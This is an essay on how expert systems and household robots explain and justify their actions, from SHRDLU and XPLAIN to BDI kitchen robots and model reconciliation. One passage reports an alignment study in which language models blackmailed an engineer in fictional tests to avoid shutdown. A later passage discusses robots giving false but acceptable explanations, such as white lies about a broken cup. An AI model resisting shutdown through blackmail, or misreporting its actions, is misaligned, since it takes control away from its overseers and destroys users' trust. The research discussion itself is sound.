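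A robot in the flat would also have less information than SHRDLU, which started with complete information about the size, colour and position of every object. SHRDLU's blocks could not rotate, and its rule for support was that an object rests on whatever is directly below its centre of gravity, which fails for a toy bridge. A real robot has to rely on its camera, and if it mistook a full cup for an empty one, its stored goals would not reveal the mistake.

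Accidents are even harder for the program to explain. Near the end of the dialogue, the user asks why it dropped a large block that it had never dropped. It answers, "I can't explain a non-existent event." The reply suits a trick question, but the program gives it because it searched its memory for a drop and found none. Only procedures that pursue goals store events there, and no procedure has the goal of letting a cup slip. If a real arm spilled tea over the man and he asked why, he would therefore get the same reply.

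## The Digitalis Advisor: why a program could not justify its own rules

SHRDLU failed to justify its methods, but this harmed nobody because its blocks were simulated. Doctors need a program to justify its methods when it recommends doses of digitalis, a drug that can kill.

Digitalis, a group of drugs originally made from foxgloves, strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. Doctors find it hard to prescribe because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and some patients are much more sensitive than others. In the 1970s, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the Digitalis Therapy Advisor to help. A doctor entered information about the patient, and the program recommended a dose. The doctor then entered how the patient had responded, and the program adjusted the dose. It recommended less for patients with conditions that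 make digitalis more dangerous, such as low potassium or high calcium in the blood.

William Swartout, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the Digitalis Advisor routines that described its steps in English. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports informal trials from the spring of 1979, in which medical students and doctors in specialist training ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered himself. When one user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, he explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program had allowed for the surgery, but it could not have given this explanation.

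### What the program could recite

The old Advisor could describe how it dealt with calcium. If the calcium level in the blood was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium through a drip, it set a reduction factor to 0.75, which lowered a dose of 0.20 milligrams to 0.15. It also added high calcium to a list called "reasons of reduction". Despite its name, the list held only the names of conditions and did not connect calcium with the heart.

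When the program prompted for the calcium level, the doctor could type "why?". The program then displayed its top goal (beginning therapy), a step toward that goal (checking sensitivities), and its current task (checking the sensitivity due to calcium). It produced this answer by moving up a tree of goals, as SHRDLU did. The answer accurately described what the program was doing, but it didn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis.

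Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares the program to a cook who bakes a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmers knew why high calcium called for a lower dose and used that reasoning to write the step. They left that reasoning out of the program because it could carry out the step without it.

The missing justification matters most in unusual cases. A cook who doesn't know what baking powder does can't tell whether a recipe will work without it. Similarly, Swartout argued that a doctor needs to know the reasoning behind a rule to notice when a patient's case is beyond what the program can handle.

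Swartout saw two main problems with having a programmer type a reason beside each rule. Someone might later change the rule and forget to update the text, so the program would give an outdated reason, and the programmer would have to anticipate every question. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (1991), Moore and Paris, who worked on a later system of the same kind, ruled out prewritten text because of the first problem. They required a program to build its explanations from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem.

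### How XPLAIN kept the reasoning

Swartout's remedy was to have one program write the Advisor and keep a record of how it did so. He called the system XPLAIN. It has five parts:

- The domain model contains facts about causes and effects in the body, of the kind that medical students learn from textbooks. It does not include any advice about what to do.
- The domain principles are general methods for treating patients. Each has a goal, a pattern of facts that must hold for the method to make sense, and the method itself.
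- The Writer is an automatic programmer. It combines the principles with the facts to produce the Advisor.
- The refinement structure is a tree of goals that the Writer leaves behind. It shows how each general goal led to more specific ones.
- The English generator turns parts of this record into sentences when a doctor asks a question.

The example of low potassium uses this small part of the domain model, in which arrows mean "causes" or "may cause":

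```
Low potassium   ──┐
High calcium    ──┼──> Increased automaticity ──> Ventricular fibrillation
More digitalis  ──┘                               (dangerous)
```

Automaticity is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping blood. The Writer gets from these facts to a rule about potassium as follows:

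1. It starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and divides it into subgoals. One of these is to anticipate toxicity, which means checking whether the patient is unusually likely to be poisoned.
2. It finds a principle for anticipating the toxicity of any drug. The principle applies if a finding in the patient and a higher dose of the drug can both cause the same dangerous change. In that case, the method is to check for the finding and give less of the drug if it is present.
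3. It searches the domain model for findings that fit. Low potassium fits because both it and digitalis increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation. High calcium fits for the same reason.
4. It puts the specific terms into the method, which gives "if potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis; otherwise, maintain it". It adds this step to the tree below "anticipate toxicity" and saves the facts that matched.
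5. It keeps dividing the steps until it reaches operations that the computer can perform directly, such as multiplication.

The Writer does all this before any doctor uses the Advisor. When the finished program prompts the doctor for a potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the English generator finds the step in the tree. It states the goal above that step, then the facts that matched the principle, then the method. The table compares this answer with the old Advisor's. The old answer that Swartout printed is for calcium, but the old program checked potassium in a parallel step.

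| What the doctor may want to know | Old Advisor | Advisor written by XPLAIN |
|---|---|---|
| What is the program doing? | Beginning therapy by checking sensitivities, at present the one due to potassium | Anticipating digitalis toxicity |
| Why does potassium matter? | No answer | Low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis also increases automaticity |
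| What will the program do about it? | No answer | Reduce the dose if potassium is low |

If the doctor then asks why the program needs the calcium level, the program gives a shorter answer that leaves out what it has already explained and states that calcium works in the same way as potassium.

XPLAIN's justification describes how the potassium rule came about, whereas the household robot's remark about the rug could have been unfaithful. If a programmer deleted the arrow from low potassium to automaticity and ran the Writer again, the rule and its justification would both disappear from the Advisor.

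XPLAIN also adapts its answers to the audience. The old Advisor described every step in its code, including bookkeeping such as removing a condition from a list of "degradable conditions". In XPLAIN, a programmer can label such steps once, in the general principle, so that doctors don't see them but the program's maintainers can.

### An error in the old rules

Having to supply reasons exposed a mistake in the old Advisor. It treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another condition that made patients sensitive to digitalis, and it set the reduction factor to 0.67. The program could describe this step as well as it could describe the one for calcium.

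Swartout and his colleagues discovered the problem because the Writer has to handle patients with two conditions at once. If both conditions had a reduction factor of 0.8, a dose of 0.25 milligrams would fall to 0.20 and then to 0.16. Before applying two reductions in a row, the Writer checks that neither condition causes the other and that having both is worse than having one. The researchers realised that myxedema would not pass these checks. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should therefore have included the disease in its calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body.

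This is better evidence for Swartout's approach than the improved wording of the answers. He judged the wording by comparing printed examples and reported no trial in which doctors used both versions. The myxedema error was a fault in the treatment rules, and nothing in the old program's explanations had pointed to it.

### What XPLAIN could not justify

XPLAIN can explain why the Advisor reduces the dose, but not why it reduces it by a particular amount. The arrows in the domain model have no numbers, so when the Writer needs one, it prompts the developer to type it in. In XPLAIN's own example, the factor for high calcium is 0.8 instead of the old program's 0.75, and a doctor who noticed the difference could not learn why from the program.

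XPLAIN also could not show doctors how much a recommendation mattered. Swartout imagines that at 11 p.m. the Advisor recommends no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 milligrams. Staff who followed this exactly would have to wake the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for so long that a few hours make little difference, and most doctors would give the dose earlier. The program could not point this out because it represented the drug's effects on the heart but not the patient's need for sleep.

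He also suggested keeping old versions of the program, with notes on what had changed and why. For example, an early version cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, and a later one made smaller cuts for smaller shortages. A doctor returning after a long absence might wonder why a patient with slightly low potassium now received a smaller reduction. The program could use the notes to explain the change.

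### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections, had a similar gap. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor typed "WHY". MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply, which counted an infection caught outside hospital as strong evidence (a weight of 0.8) that the organism belonged to a certain family of bacteria. If the doctor typed "WHY" again, MYCIN gave the higher goal of identifying the organism. It never explained what being in hospital had to do with the kind of bacteria.

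William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. By April he had written an essay about why he could not understand one of its simplest rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He knew what the words meant but not why the rule was right, and he wondered in what sense MYCIN could be reasoning if it did not understand the rule either.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the missing steps. The body deposits tetracycline in growing bones, and the drug permanently discolours the teeth. Doctors avoid drugs that cause such undesirable changes. None of this was in MYCIN, which needed only the child's age. A doctor who knew that the danger was stained teeth would probably still give tetracycline to a child with a deadly infection that no other drug could cure, but the rule alone provides no basis for making that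 exception.

Clancey's experience suggests that Swartout was often too optimistic in assuming that whoever wrote a rule had a reason a computer could record. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they normally went through. An automatic programmer can't preserve reasoning that the experts no longer use, although it may force someone to reconstruct it.

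Clancey also found no natural place for a justification to stop. A teacher could go on to explain the chemistry of how tetracycline binds in the bones, but most people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar. He remarked that nobody feels the need to ask why people don't want black teeth. Some rules need very little explanation, such as MYCIN's rule that male patients are not pregnant.

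An explanation can satisfy people and still be wrong. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful, so a program that repeated the explanation could give sound advice while justifying it incorrectly.

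### From proof to design record

*Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) revises Clancey's earlier view of justification. He had originally thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct, but now preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of why people wrote the rule as they did and how earlier versions had failed in use. He argued that people can find any number of reasons for or against the same rule as circumstances change. He also regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and thought it would have been more accurate to describe them as the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

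Clancey gave the age limit in the tetracycline rule as 8 in 1983 and as 7 in 1993. The explanation about growing bones gives no reason to prefer either age. If a design record listed who chose the limit and the evidence for it, a doctor could at least judge whether to trust it.

Such a note would not prove that the rule was right. If the programmers of the old Digitalis Advisor had recorded their reasons for the myxedema rule, the rule would still have been mistaken, but later programmers could have seen which medical belief it depended on and checked it. For the household robot, an engineer might note that she raised the penalty for spills after hot tea burned someone in a trial, so that later engineers would know what the penalty was for.

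### Reasons from a language model

Swartout considered having a program read finished code and work out the reasons behind it. This would have let programmers explain software written without explanations in mind. He rejected the idea because the program would need as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and because several interpretations might fit the same code.

Language models have largely removed the first obstacle, because a model trained on medical texts can explain the tetracycline rule even if nobody stored a reason with it. The second obstacle remains. If a doctor asks such a model why the old Advisor used a factor of 0.75 for calcium, it might suggest a clinical trial, a cautious guess or a convenient round number. All are plausible, but the model cannot determine which is true unless someone at MIT wrote the reason down.

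A wrong guess about a designer's reason can do harm even when it sounds sensible. Suppose a language model controls what the household robot says, and nobody has told it about the scalds. If the old man asks why the robot keeps clearing his table, the robot may well answer that a tidy table is more pleasant. He replies that he doesn't mind a mess and tells the robot to stop, which puts him at risk of scalding himself again. His daughter could prevent this by giving the model her reason. An engineer could also make the robot tell the old man when an answer is a guess, so that he knows to ask his daughter.

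### Training models on reasons

AI companies now also use written reasons to train models to behave well where no rule applies. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, reorganised around five values, such as minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. OpenAI hopes that models that understand these values will use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. It is exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles, including why they matter.

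Choosing examples that teach a reason is difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples too many considerations support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on hard cases. The household robot would have the same problem if it learned only from examples in which people remove hot, unattended cups from the edge of a crowded table. It couldn't tell whether the reason was heat, clutter or the risk of breakage. An example with a cup of hot tea in the middle of an otherwise empty table would be more informative.

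The most detailed evidence on training with reasons comes from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests, averaged over three scenarios.

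The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about its role, be open and respect established rules. They removed the instruction and trained the model only on the responses, in which the AI still resisted temptation but discussed its ethics and values more. In a further experiment, the AI faced no temptation and instead gave thoughtful advice to users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or escaping oversight. The table shows the results and the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

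| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| AI resists and discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| AI advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The amount of text does not explain the large difference between 15 and 3 per cent. The researchers found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set. The advice examples are even more impressive, because they were much less like the tests and worked with a fraction of the text. Their quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without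 this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

Models trained this way may also cope better with unfamiliar situations. Anthropic trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on scenarios like those in the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the table.

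Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their results support this but don't isolate the effect of reasons. The added instruction also encouraged openness and deference to people, so the better responses may have differed in attitude as well as in how much they explained. The researchers say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

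They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well and the narrator explains why. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. However, they had learned to describe Claude's values without fully adopting them, as they still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think".

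*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found a similar benefit on ordinary language tasks. Adding written reasons to the training examples improved models' results on kinds of task they had not seen in training, particularly for smaller models. Graduates also compared samples of 50 explanations per model on each of four tasks, and rated those from a small model trained with reasons above those from an untrained model ten times its size. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem, not how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning.

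Neither study compared training on a bare rule with training on the same rule plus its reason, which would be the closest test of Swartout's idea. Claude wrote the reasons in the Anthropic experiments, guided by the researchers' instructions and the constitution, rather than taking them from a record of the designers' decisions. Training then spread their influence across the network's weights, so the network has no equivalent of XPLAIN's tree. If a robot trained this way left a glass of cold water on the table and explained that only hot drinks were dangerous, an engineer could not trace a stored link from the action to that reason. She would have to run experiments to find out whether the reason had affected the action, as researchers have begun to do with self-driving models.

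## A kitchen robot that decides when and what to explain

An engineer can trace a robot's action to a stored reason if the robot keeps its goals and plans in a readable form. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Cong Wang, Roberto Calandra and Verena Klös used this kind of software to study when a household robot should volunteer an explanation and what the explanation should include.

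In the main example, a user asks a robot to load the used cups from the kitchen table into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, so she expects it to go there first. Instead it drives to the dishwasher and opens it. It may still do the job well, but she can't tell whether it has understood her.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Besides its beliefs and goals, a belief-desire-intention robot has a library of plans to choose from. Wang and colleagues treat desires and goals as the same thing, because their robot adopts every task it receives. An engineer writes each plan in three parts:

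- The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, such as a new order.
- The context condition is what the robot must believe for the plan to apply.
- The body is a list of steps, each of which is either an action or a smaller plan.

When something happens, the software looks for a plan with a matching trigger and a condition that agrees with the robot's beliefs. The robot commits itself to that plan, which becomes an intention. Simplified plans for the cups might look like this:

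```
STORE THE USED CUPS
  Trigger:    an order to load the cups
  Condition:  there are used cups on the table
  Body:       1. Open the dishwasher if needed (smaller plan)
              2. Go to the table and pick up a cup
              3. Go to the dishwasher and put the cup in

OPEN THE DISHWASHER IF NEEDED
  Trigger:    step 1 of the plan above
  Condition:  the door is closed
  Body:       1. Go to the dishwasher
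              2. Open the door
```

The intentions form a tree, as SHRDLU's goals did. SHRDLU stored only the goal above each action, but this robot also has the belief that made each plan apply, so it can mention the closed door. The answer is faithful because the software checked that belief before choosing the plan.

### What people found useful

Wang and colleagues surveyed 33 volunteers from universities online, most of them aged 25 to 34. The volunteers saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot and read about up to six chores in which the robot did something unexpected. For each chore, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. They then rated the usefulness of six explanations, also from 1 to 5.

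Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. For example, if half the people wanted an explanation of one action, about 77 per cent would want one for an action one point more surprising. The table shows the average usefulness of each kind of explanation, with examples adapted to the dishwasher.

| Content of the explanation | Example | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
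| The action | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | "I am cleaning the kitchen." | 1.59 |
| Many current intentions | "I am going to open the dishwasher, go to the table, pick up the cups and load them." | 3.34 |
| Many current beliefs | "The cups are on the table, the dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it while holding things." | 3.88 |
| Key circumstances and an unnecessary extra step | "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it, and then I will go to the table." | 4.06 |
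| Key circumstances | "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it." | 4.38 |

Stating the goal was hardly more useful than repeating the action, probably because the user had set the task and already knew the goal. The survey was small, and the volunteers read about robots instead of living with one, but a gap as wide as 1.59 to 4.38 is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of the top three is much less certain.

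### Detecting a surprising action

The first of the paper's two algorithms decides when to explain. For every action *a*, the software stores a set N(*a*) of actions the user expects next. It checks whether each action in a plan is in the set for the action before it. If it isn't, the robot explains the action, and the software adds it to that set.

Suppose the robot has just acknowledged the order about the cups, and the user expects it to go to the table:

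1. The stored set is N(acknowledge the order) = {go to the table}.
2. The next action is "go to the dishwasher", which is not in the set, so the robot has to explain it.
3. The set becomes {go to the table, go to the dishwasher}, and the robot will not explain the same move tomorrow.
4. The following action is "open the door". An engineer has already listed this as something people expect after a robot goes to a dishwasher, so the robot opens the door without comment.

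If all the sets started empty, the robot would explain every new pair of actions once, which could make its first days in a home tiresome. Engineers can avoid this by filling in common pairs beforehand. They can also keep separate sets for different people, since a visitor may not know why the robot is going to the kitchen, even though the person who ordered it cleaned does.

The method is simple but ignores circumstances. After explaining one trip to a closed dishwasher, the robot would say nothing the next time, even if the dishwasher was already open and full of clean plates. The method also treats an action as expected after a single explanation, whether or not the user was in the room to hear it.

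### Choosing what to mention

The second algorithm puts together the content of the explanation. For the trip to the dishwasher, it works as follows:

1. It collects the conditions of the current plan and of the plans above it. These are "the door is closed" and "there are used cups on the table".
2. It goes through the rest of the current plan, looking for an action that changes one of these conditions. Going to the dishwasher changes only the robot's position. Opening the door changes "the door is closed", so the search stops there.
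3. It returns the conditions and the actions up to that point.

In English, the resulting explanation is "There are used cups on the table and the dishwasher is closed, so I am going to the dishwasher to open it." The paper's formal listing collects conditions only from the plans above the current one, which would miss the closed door, but the paper's description in words also includes the current plan's conditions.

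The user might still wonder why the robot doesn't fetch the cups first and open the door when it comes back. It can't open the door while holding things, but the algorithm would include this reason in an explanation only if an engineer had written it as a condition of a plan. In the plans above, the reason is implicit in the order of the steps, much as the old Digitalis Advisor's medical reasoning was implicit in its rules. Wang and colleagues have tested their algorithms in a software simulation but not yet on a physical robot.

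*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) deals with questions about alternatives. In its example, a program can get coffee from a kitchen, from a colleague called Ann or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the program fetches its own. If a user asks why, the full answer has six parts, including that Ann is out and that the program prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the program leaves out everything that applies equally to both cards. That answer has only two parts: the program had its own card, and it prefers to use that one.

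These shorter answers depend on knowing which alternative the user has in mind. Winikoff had 104 people compare full and contrastive explanations in six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, the full one in two, and neither clearly in the other two. In one scenario, a robot explained why it flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it. Winikoff suspects that people had never expected it to toss the pancake and wanted to hear that the pancake was ready.

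Plans also can't explain every failure. If a robot never reaches the kitchen because its navigation software is stuck, the cause isn't in the tree of intentions. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave a home robot a separate explainer for each part of its software and a selector that chooses which one should answer. In 180 test cases, this design identified causes more accurately and answered faster than two designs without a selector.

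### Goals, beliefs and appearances

Explanations that mention goals did better in a larger study. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, showed 468 people in the UK a list of 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation. Some explanations gave the robot's belief, such as that it prepared a meal because "it was close to a usual mealtime". Others gave its goal, combined a goal with a belief, or only repeated the action. Each person rated seven explanations of each kind from 1 to 7, so the total for each kind could range from 7 to 49.

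The median total was 42 for combined explanations, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for repeating the action. The difference between beliefs and goals was not statistically significant. Combined explanations came top or joint top for 64 per cent of people.

The two surveys probably disagree about goals because the user in the kitchen had given the order herself, while Kopecka and colleagues described actions without mentioning any order, so their readers may not have known the goal. A robot should therefore keep track of who set a task. The daughter who told the household robot to clear the table needs to hear about circumstances, while her father may also need to hear the goal.

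Kopecka and colleagues generated their explanations from a tree with "To meet the user's need" at the top. This stated purpose fits everything the robot does, so it would not tell the old man which need an empty table meets.

A robot's looks may also affect the explanations people expect from it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people a picture of one of three robots: a one-armed Toyota machine, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Participants wrote the explanations they would expect from that robot for ten chores, which produced 1,800 answers.

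The researchers counted an answer as human-like if it implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose. The share of such answers rose from 64 per cent for the Toyota robot to 72 for Nao and 74 for Nadine. The trend is weak, and the definition is broad enough to include "The fridge was empty", because the robot would have to perceive this. Only four answers mentioned feelings. People were more likely to expect mentions of sensors and scanning from the Toyota robot, and they expected fewer references to a user's instructions from more human-like robots.

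Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals therefore suit what most people expect, even from a robot that looks like a machine. They could also mislead people, because when a robot says it "wanted" to keep the plant healthy, the word may refer only to an entry in a list of goals.

### What people ask household robots

These surveys supplied the "why" questions, so they could not measure how often people would ask them. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues showed 100 participants a selection from 15 short videos of robots doing chores and seven written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Participants wrote their own questions that they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The researchers removed commands and unclear entries, then sorted the remaining 1,893 questions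 into 12 categories.

| Category | Share of questions | Example from a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the home | 8.1% | "Was the cat afraid of you?" |
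| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How the robot knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Beliefs, feelings and opinions | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
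| Technical details | 2.7% | "Do you need to be charged?" |

Few of these questions were about purpose. Only 16, less than 1 per cent, were about which goal the robot was pursuing. The "why" questions were mostly about particular actions, alternatives, failures and the order of steps, and the researchers needed no category for questions about why a chore was worth doing. Some "why" questions could still be answered with a purpose, for example that eggs go in the fridge to stay fresh.

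Participants also rated "why" questions as less important than most others, with an average of 3.58, and rated questions about possible problems highest, at 4.01. If the old man shares these priorities, he will care more about what the robot does when it drops a cup than about why it chose the counter.

Purpose may have come up so rarely because the robots were doing chores with obvious purposes, such as washing dishes. Participants also watched each robot for about half a minute, and none of them lived with a robot that repeatedly took away their tea because someone else had told it to. The results are a good guide to what a household robot should record, but they don't reliably show how often people would question a task that someone else had set.

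Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model will make up answers if the robot hasn't recorded the facts. A robot with the two algorithms for surprising actions could explain the closed dishwasher, but it would need other records to tell the user how long the job took or whether the cups came out clean.

### Model reconciliation

A user who still wonders why the robot didn't fetch the cups first is missing a fact about the robot. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot find such facts by comparing its model of the task with the user's. The robot then tells her the smallest correction to her model that makes its plan look sensible.

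A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with the requirements, effects and cost of each action. Let R be the robot's model and H the user's version of it. C(π, M) is the cost of a plan π according to model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot needs to explain itself if

C(π, R) = C\*(R), but C(π, H) > C\*(H).

In other words, the plan is the cheapest one according to the robot's model, but the user thinks there is a cheaper one. An explanation is a set E of corrections to H, each of which brings it closer to R. The explanation is complete if

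C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E),

which means that the corrected user can find no cheaper plan. The smallest set that achieves this is called a minimally complete explanation.

Suppose there is one cup and every action has a cost of 1. The robot's plan has a total cost of 6: go to the dishwasher, open it, go to the table, pick up the cup, return to the dishwasher and put the cup in. The user wrongly believes that the dishwasher is already open and that the robot can open doors with a cup in its gripper. The table shows how each correction changes the plan she would expect.

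| What the robot tells her | Cheapest plan she can then see | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fetch the cup and put it in | 4 |
| The dishwasher is closed | Fetch the cup, open the door and put it in | 5 |
| It needs an empty gripper to open doors | Fetch the cup and put it in | 4 |
| Both facts | The robot's own plan | 6 |

Once she knows both facts, her best alternative is to fetch the cup, set it down, open the door, pick the cup up again and put it in, which has a cost of 7. The minimally complete explanation is therefore "The dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it while holding a cup." The kitchen robot's answer was incomplete because it mentioned only the closed door. If the user were also wrong about the robot's battery life, the explanation would leave that out because it doesn't affect the plan.

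The shortest explanation may stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot called Fetch, which may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before driving. Tucking in the arm also lowers the body. A user who knows none of this will accept the plan when she hears that Fetch must tuck in its arm to move. But if she later learns that Fetch must also lower its body, but not that tucking in the arm does this, the plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation can prevent this by including every fact that might matter.

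The goal is part of each model, so the robot can also correct a user who is wrong about the goal. It could tell the old man that its goal is an empty table, not a clean cup. But neither model contains a reason for the goal.

The method also assumes that the robot knows the user's model and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the software can. The first assumption is unrealistic in most homes. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes one remedy, a dialogue in which the robot offers an explanation and learns what the user believes from her response.

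*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only the user's question to generate an explanation. The system controls a wheelchair-mounted robot arm built for people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why the arm can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches her words to "green_mug" in the robot's list of known objects. It then finds that the robot hasn't located a green mug nearby and tells her so. If she replies that the cup is right there, the system can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, or add the cup to the robot's model.

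In simulated tests, the system correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79 per cent of cases in which an unmet requirement blocked an action. Many of the errors came from the robot's labels. For example, it stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a glossary raised the score to 92 per cent. A similar language model that received the camera image, but not the robot's records, did considerably worse. Besch and colleagues leave disagreements about goals to future work.

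### An acceptable explanation or the true one

Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the robot's own model, so the robot cannot deliberately tell the user something false. Sheh and Monteath also think a service robot should reconcile its model with the user's, but they would let it give an explanation the user is likely to accept, even if it is not the true one.

Their view is defensible because the user wants to know what to expect from the robot, and the full truth may not help her. Sheh and Monteath point out that a program could print its entire memory at every step and nobody would understand it. We also don't usually call it lying when people explain their decisions without knowing what caused them, which Sheh and Monteath say happens often because much of human decision-making is not conscious.

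A false explanation can also be shorter than a true one. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One takes a roundabout route because of rubble in several places, and the other asks why. A full explanation would have to list every pile of rubble, but the searcher could instead claim, falsely, that a certain door is blocked. This makes the route look sensible and saves time on a bad radio link.

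The researchers asked 147 people about this white lie and about another kind of answer, that the left and right parts of the building are not connected on the upper side. The second answer is true, but the searcher had not reasoned that way when planning the route. When both teammates were human, more than half approved of the second answer and 15 per cent objected. Approval was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave this answer to a person. Opinion on the white lie was more divided, and support fell if the deceived person would find out.

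People in the study thus distinguished true statements that do not describe how the robot decided from false statements about the world. Sheh and Monteath's proposal could permit both. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey of the field, gives an example of each. A robot that solves a mathematics problem with a complicated formula might explain the answer with a simple diagram. A robot might also break a cup, buy a replacement and tell the owner that the old one was dirty, or that the new one is a birthday present. Most people would be furious if they found out. The survey adds that if robots often lied, their explanations would lose their meaning.

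*Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (2026) raises a further objection, which applies even if nobody intends to deceive. Fluent explanations tailored to the listener, such as those language models write, can make a robot seem more capable than it is, so people trust it too much.

Sheh and Monteath would still give investigators the true reason, but it is hard to keep the explanations for users and investigators separate. After an accident, the user becomes a witness, and her account will include whatever the robot told her.

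The wheelchair robot is the best practical argument for truthful explanations. Its user can correct it because it reports its actual beliefs, even when they are wrong. If it cited the distance to the cup when the problem was its vision software, she would not know what to correct.

Simplifying an explanation is harmless by comparison, as long as it stays true and the user can ask for more. For example, the kitchen robot doesn't need to list every belief it has about cups.

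## A simulated car that shows its objective through chosen examples

The kitchen robot could explain its trip to the dishwasher in one sentence because a closed door is a single fact. Trade-offs are harder to put into words. Suppose a self-driving car has to change lanes quickly before a turn and suddenly brakes to slip in behind another car. A passenger who knew the car puts safety well ahead of speed would expect this, but anyone else might be frightened. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed preparing passengers by showing them how the car drives in a few carefully chosen situations.

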